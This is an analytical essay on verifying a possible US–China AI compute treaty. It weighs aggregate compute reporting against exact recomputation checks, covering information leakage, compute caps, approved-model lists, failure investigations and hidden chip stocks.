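Daley (August 2026) argues in War on the Rocks that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. A series of aggregate statements could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of which chips are available and when they fail could show how reliable a state's computing base is. A rival could combine these figures with satellite images, power consumption, hiring and publications to work out when a new model is due. It could also store the figures and analyse them again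 with better AI, so the prover has to consider what both present and future systems might infer.

Suppose a developer reports every two weeks how it divides its compute. If the share used for research jumps from 50% to 66% and stays there for three months, a rival may reasonably suspect a large training run. Without seeing any of the developer's code, the rival can then roughly estimate the run's maximum size from the size of the cluster, and guess when to expect the model from when the research share falls.

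Even vague statements about how a company divides its effort can reveal its priorities. Anthropic says in its registration statement that demand for compute has exceeded its capacity and that its strategy prioritises frontier research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) infers from this that Anthropic sells less inference than customers would buy, and so values research compute above the revenue it could earn. Verified percentages would let a competitor draw such conclusions much more precisely.

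More accurate aggregates can also require closer access. An electricity meter doesn't show which number format or data the chips used, although both affect the energy per operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* considers a verifier who narrows the estimate by rerunning the declared work on its own hardware with the original data. This verifier would need the kind of confidential data that metering was supposed to keep private. No verifier can do this today, according to the paper.

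### Can assurance grow without more exposure?

A treaty can withhold even the figures the verifier would use to check compliance. The evaluation room could take in the register and the workload log, add up the total, and report only whether it was below the ceiling. One answer a quarter is four bits a year, and four passes in a row show nothing about the timing of experiments. The parties give up some early warning, because the verifier no longer sees a total approaching the ceiling.

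Daley calls a similar requirement "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Cankaya's room is designed to do that, since the prover supplies the plaintext and watches every output. But Daley considers it conjecture that any such system can work for frontier computing against a state, and nobody has yet built the room and let a capable adversary attack it.

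The agreement is meant to expose some information. Under the treaty in Daley's example, each state would learn about the other's schedule from the advance declarations, even if the monitoring leaked nothing. He accepts that a state with a possibly decisive lead would have little reason to join. For states that do want warning, the concern is what the checks reveal beyond the declarations. Rivals may already be able to estimate part of that from satellites and power lines, but a verified figure is more useful to them than an estimate with a wide margin of error.

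The risk that future analysis will expose secrets depends on what the verifier keeps. Years of compute totals could become more revealing as AI improves. Hashes and records of passed checks contain much less to analyse, provided the committed data are hard to guess. The prover keeps the plaintext, which Cankaya sees as an advantage for the verifier, because newer software in the room can screen old records and a cheating prover would have to anticipate methods that don't exist yet.

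Daley's warning therefore applies most strongly to inspections and to frequent, detailed aggregates, where getting more assurance usually means revealing more. It applies less to random challenges in a working room. In the example with ten permitted faults, making ten times as many checks raised the maximum yearly leak by only 33 bits.

If the room is breached, however, it could reveal model weights, training data and private conversations all at once. Aggregate figures reveal a little every time, but the prover can decide in advance whether that is acceptable. The leading developer probably has more to fear from a breach because its weights are more valuable, while a state with few chips may care more about hiding its capacity and bottlenecks.

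## Which agreements each level of checking can support

How much a verifier needs to see depends on the rule. Some rules limit a quantity, and an accurate total may be enough to enforce them. Others concern which model is running, what it was trained on or what people use it for, and a total doesn't show any of these. The table lists six rules that states might agree on.

| Rule | Least evidence that could support it | Violation that matters |
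|---|---|---|
| Declare large training runs | Chip register and compute accounts, with frequent reports | One undeclared run |
| Cap training compute | The same, plus exact checks if the cap is low | One run above the cap |
| Stop large training, allow inference | Inspected link limits | Enough leftover capacity for one large run |
| Limit the share spent on capabilities research | A workload log that shows what each job was for | A few percentage points of compute |
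| Serve only approved models | An exact record of outputs, with sampled recomputation or proofs | 0.1% of output, or much less for a dangerous model |
| Forbid certain training data or uses | Exact records, and someone to judge them | One dataset or one conversation |

### Declaring large training runs

An agreement to declare large training runs in advance, Daley's example in War on the Rocks, is the least demanding of these. Each country could still carry out its runs, under monitoring. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both governments would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested a violation.

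States have less reason to cheat on a warning agreement than on a cap, because they give up only the chance to surprise each other. Daley considers a warning agreement weaker than a cap but still useful, and most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last.

The verifier needs at least a chip register and compute accounts. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it has to confirm about 84% of the accelerator-hours in the example centre. The reports also have to arrive in time. If all 200,000 accelerators work on one run, they reach the threshold in

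10^26 ÷ (200,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 14.5 days,

so a quarterly report could come more than two months after the run ended. Daily labels from chip telemetry would give earlier, though less certain, warning. A state could still keep its runs just below the threshold, or divide one among several companies or countries so that nobody adds up the parts.

### Capping training compute

The lower the cap on training compute, the smaller the violations a verifier has to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIRI, proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. That cap is low enough to cover models of a size that companies have already trained. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took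 about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

A run of 10^24 FLOP uses only 0.16% of the example centre's capacity for 90 days, or three and a half hours on all the chips. An audit with a 6% margin of error could overlook 37 such runs. Random challenges do much better if the prover has logged the run as something else, because 3,200 of them would catch it with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.0016)^3,200 ≈ 99%.

They would not catch it if the prover had logged the chips as idle.

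The MIRI draft combines both levels of checking. Its text on chip use (*Article VII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms, declarations of workloads, and reruns of those workloads at the treaty agency's facility.

Better algorithms would weaken even this cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, more than GPT-4's training compute. They therefore also want to ban some research. Checking chips can't show what researchers are thinking about, so states would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Exact records would still help, because they could show that a permitted run used an unapproved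 method, which would be evidence of banned research.

### Stopping large training but allowing inference

Link limits that inspectors can check may be enough for a treaty that allows the use of existing models but bans large training runs. Under the earlier assumptions, these limits leave about 1% of the example centre's capacity for a forbidden run. At that rate, the centre would need about four years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but about 15 days to reach 10^24.

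Physical evidence that is enough to verify a high threshold can therefore be useless for verifying a low one. For the MIRI draft, the verifier would also have to check what individual pods compute, because a single pod of 128 accelerators can reach the cap in under eight months. Rollouts for a hidden training site would still be possible at either threshold.

### Limiting research on capabilities

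Aggregate checks alone can't support a limit on the share of compute spent on capabilities research, because an auditor can't calculate the share without knowing what each job was for.

Random samples could narrow the 6% error that even a good audit might leave. Suppose the verifier draws 3,200 accelerator-hours at random and someone classifies each one correctly. If the true share is 15%, the estimate will be within

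1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 3,200) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

in 95% of such samples. That requires a complete log and a reader who can recognise research on capabilities. A company could still put borderline projects in the wrong category, and recomputation wouldn't expose it, because the job ran exactly as declared.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, limits capabilities directly. Alexander (2026), who contributed to the plan, gives his own view of it in *Introducing Plan A*. American and Chinese companies would keep training models, but only in "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. The two countries would raise a ceiling on capabilities at the same rate, pause in the mid-2030s at around the level of the most gifted humans, and delay superintelligence until about 2040.

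Compute totals can't show how capable a model is, so auditors would have to test the models. They would also need to know that nobody had secretly trained a stronger one. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan requires data centres that train AI to publish basic facts, such as the size of their runs, and to be able to prove which code they are running. The size of a run is an aggregate, but proving which code ran requires more detailed evidence.

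### Approved models, data and uses

To enforce a list of approved models, the verifier needs each model's hash and evidence that sampled outputs came from a model on the list. Cankaya points out that this check is unambiguous. The list might be easier to introduce than it sounds, since China already requires developers to register and test models (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Even a small share of the output can be a large violation. In the example centre, 0.1% of the output is about 400,000 tokens per second, or nearly 60 million answers of 600 tokens a day. The usual 3,200 challenges would have about a 96% chance of catching that within 90 days. At a hundredth of that share, the banned model could still write more than half a million answers a day, and the chance of catching it would fall to about 3%. Restoring the 96% chance would take 320,000 challenges. The computation is feasible, since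 proving that many requests of 1,024 tokens at FlashProve's speed would occupy one H100 for about 35 days. But accidental failures would be an obstacle unless they were much rarer than one in 100,000. A banned model could also do useful work inside the centre without sending any of it out.

Rules about training data allow a cheaper approach than random samples. The example run of 10^26 FLOP used about 1.7 × 10^13 tokens. A dataset of 60 million tokens would fill a single training step, and recomputing 3,200 random steps would find it only about 1% of the time. But a program in the evaluation room could read the entire declared dataset. A model with 10 billion weights would need

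2 × 10^10 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP

to do so, about a third of a per cent of the compute for the run. Recomputation would then only have to confirm that the prover trained on the data it declared. A single step on undeclared data would still probably escape.

Forbidden uses are the hardest to police because a single conversation can do harm. Sampling could support a ban on running large-scale fraud from a data centre, but not a promise that nobody will ever get help with a weapon. Someone must also decide what counts as a forbidden use, and Cankaya warns that simple keyword searches can fail when people try to evade them.

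### Cankaya's case against relying on totals

The reasoning behind Cankaya's doubts about aggregates comes down to five steps:

1. A treaty will contain rules about which models people may build and run, and what they may use them for.
2. Breaking those rules in secret could give a state a strategic advantage, so the checks must withstand a capable adversary.
3. Very different workloads can have the same total compute and the same split between training and inference.
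4. A state can therefore break the rules without changing either figure.
5. To prevent this, the verifier needs evidence that identifies each individual workload, and some way to detect workloads that leave no evidence.

The third step is hard to dispute, and the fourth follows from it for any rule about content. Whether the second step holds depends on the treaty. Cankaya thinks the need for robust checks is clearest if the treaty covers military systems.

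The first step is the weakest, partly because Cankaya himself expects the rules under negotiation to depend largely on what the parties can verify. Negotiators who had only registers and meters might settle for a ceiling on compute. The fourth step would then fail, because nobody can exceed a ceiling without changing the true total. The remaining danger would be that the verifier measures the total badly, which is a serious risk at 10^24 FLOP and a much smaller one at 10^26.

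The argument holds for agreements that restrict AI computing to approved models, training data and uses. For agreements that require declarations or set high caps, it shows only that the aggregates need good supporting evidence.

### When coarse checks may be enough

Supporters of coarse checks argue that large violations are hard to hide. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who can question staff, look at equipment and read digital records could already make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. It compares hiding one to taking off in a plane without the air-traffic controller noticing. That seems right for a run that occupies tens of thousands of accelerators in a declared data centre for months, but it doesn't follow for a run that takes three and a half hours.

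Coarse checks are also less intrusive for governments. Drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, Daley compares missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and its factory may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection regime, partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality.

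Daley places AI computing between missile silos and biological weapons. A large cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the military. Aggregate checks rely on this visibility. Insisting on exact checks could bring negotiations to the same point at which talks on biological weapons failed. A partial agreement may still be worth having, and Harack and colleagues argue that strict governance of even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful.

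The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects the whole approach. It calls treating AI like a countable weapon a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over the inputs to it. This is a good objection to the idea that counting FLOP measures military strength, but a poor one to verification, since the inputs the institute lists include computing power and chip factories, which inspectors can count.

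### Aggregates everywhere, exact checks on a sample

The two levels work better together. Suppose a state has ten data centres like the one in the examples, with two million accelerators in total. Every site keeps a chip register and compute accounts, sends daily telemetry labels, and records the hashes of its boundary traffic. Each quarter, the verifier issues 3,200 random challenges, divided among the sites in proportion to their compute.

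If every challenge passes, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the records are false. Cankaya gives the same figure for 3,000 checks. For this state, 0.1% of the records equals the work of 2,000 accelerators, or 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP a quarter. The verifier would need ten times as many challenges to get the same assurance about each centre separately.

The aggregates then help the verifier decide where to look more closely. In the telemetry example, 1% of the servers in one centre were secretly training, and a quarter of the alarms were real. A verifier who picked records at random would need about 320 challenges for a 96% chance of finding a false one. If the verifier picked only from the records behind the alarms, 11 challenges would be enough, because 1 − 0.75^11 ≈ 0.96. If the prover disguised the training so that only one alarm in eight was real, the verifier would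 need 24. The verifier still has to continue random challenges, because a prover may find a way to cheat that triggers no alarms.

Idle chips are the weak point of this design. If 7% of the compute is idle and meters and inspections can confirm that 90% of it is unused, the remaining 0.7% could perform 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP a quarter across the ten centres. Adding the compute that false records could hide brings the total to about 5 × 10^25. A state that could pool all of it would need half a year to exceed a cap of 10^26 and less than two days to exceed one of 10^24. Better evidence about idle chips would therefore help enforce either cap more than further challenges would.

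### Error or cheating?

A failed challenge calls for the agreed investigation that Cankaya wants. He recalls the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence, and he wants the parties to test the system first, so that they know its usual false alarms. He leaves the steps of the investigation open, because they are partly a political matter. It could go like this:

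1. The evaluation room repeats the check with a second copy of the data.
2. The verifier challenges another 100 records from the same server and day.
3. Inspectors run a known job on the suspect server and compare its results with its fault log.
4. If the failure is still unexplained, the prover grants wider access under terms agreed beforehand, and a joint panel decides whether the cause was error or cheating.

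The extra records make it easy to tell accidental failures from undeclared work. If one honest record in a thousand fails by accident, the chance of two or more failures among 100 records is about 0.5%. If the server spent a tenth of its time on undeclared work, two or more failures are almost certain.

A broken chip can also produce many failures in a row, so inspectors watch it run a known job. If it keeps making the same mistakes, it is probably faulty. If it suddenly works perfectly, the earlier failures need more explanation, though some faults come and go.

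Verifiers can't recompute a result if the data are missing. The parties could limit the number of missing records allowed, whatever the cause, so that a prover gains little by blaming a failed drive.

The parties also need a limit on the total number of failures. At the same accidental failure rate, eight or more of the 3,200 quarterly challenges would fail in 1.7% of quarters, or about once in 15 years. In the agreement Daley describes in War on the Rocks, the parties decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. Otherwise, each government would choose the standard of proof after learning who was accused.

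### Data centres that nobody declared

None of these checks covers a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Its operator submits no accounts, it has no taps or meters, and it isn't on the list from which the verifier draws samples, so increasing the number of challenges from 3,200 to 3.2 million would not help.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses features built into the chips, two use network taps and analogue sensors, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. In a declared data centre, one layer may detect a violation that another misses. A hidden site would have neither taps nor sensors, so those two layers cannot back each other up there. Finding the site depends on people, intelligence and records of where the chips went.

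Chip tracking starts by subtracting the number of chips that inspectors have found or know to be scrapped from the number that factories made, which gives the number missing. That number is uncertain today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), for example, estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power.

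Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects a joint search to locate 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% of two million H100s, it would have 30,000 hidden chips. At 40% utilisation, these chips could perform about 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and would pass MIRI's cap in a day. The range in Epoch AI's estimate is more than 40 times as wide as this hidden stock. To locate 98.5% of chips, the parties would need access to each other's sites and far better records than outside researchers have, including chip companies' sales records.

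The MIRI draft would combine supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. It bans groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues argue that new production will not soon make old chips irrelevant, because the risk comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total.

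Plan A can tolerate more missing chips than a long halt like MIRI's, because AI in the monitored centres keeps improving. Alexander writes that the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage, and the plan is meant to achieve its aims before then. Under a long halt, the hidden project would have the same few chips but much more time, and no open competitor would be moving ahead of it.

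Both plans also depend on algorithms not improving too fast. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040* (2026), objected that researchers might find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that Plan A includes significant efforts to slow such progress. If those efforts failed, counting chips and checking what the declared chips compute would both lose most of their value.

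Hidden chips also limit how useful it is to make the other checks more precise. If 1.5% of a state's chips are missing, reducing undetected work at the declared sites from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers total undetected computing only from about 1.6% to 1.5%. Finding a tenth of the missing chips would lower that total more.

### Talks and tools in late 2026

No treaty of this kind is close, but the United States and China have begun to talk about AI. President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, and according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), his meeting with President Xi helped the two countries approach AI more pragmatically. The Center for American Progress urged them to use a second meeting, planned for September, to gain time for safety work to catch up.

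The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its bilateral AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It refers to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

The two countries' interests are a larger obstacle than the agenda. The National Institute for Public Policy warns that China, which is behind in several critical areas, gains if everyone else slows down. Alexander similarly argues that China might sign because an enforced tie is better than losing. Neither argument gives the leading country a reason to sign unless it fears the technology itself or doubts that its lead will last.

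The tools are not ready either. Alexander puts the monitoring technology for Plan A one to two years away. Amodo, which is building prototypes for the plan, has graded the 17 engineering projects that its approach needs. *Fides*, an open-source testbed for one part of the system, summarises the grades as four projects active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, so either a count is wrong or a project appears twice, but either way most of the work is behind schedule or has not begun. The field is also small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

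Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The available tools suggest a similar order. With existing methods, governments could register chips, declare large runs and admit inspectors. A list of approved models would have to wait for working gateways and evaluation rooms. Rules on training data would take longer still, unless developers began keeping snapshots and hashes of their runs before any treaty required it.
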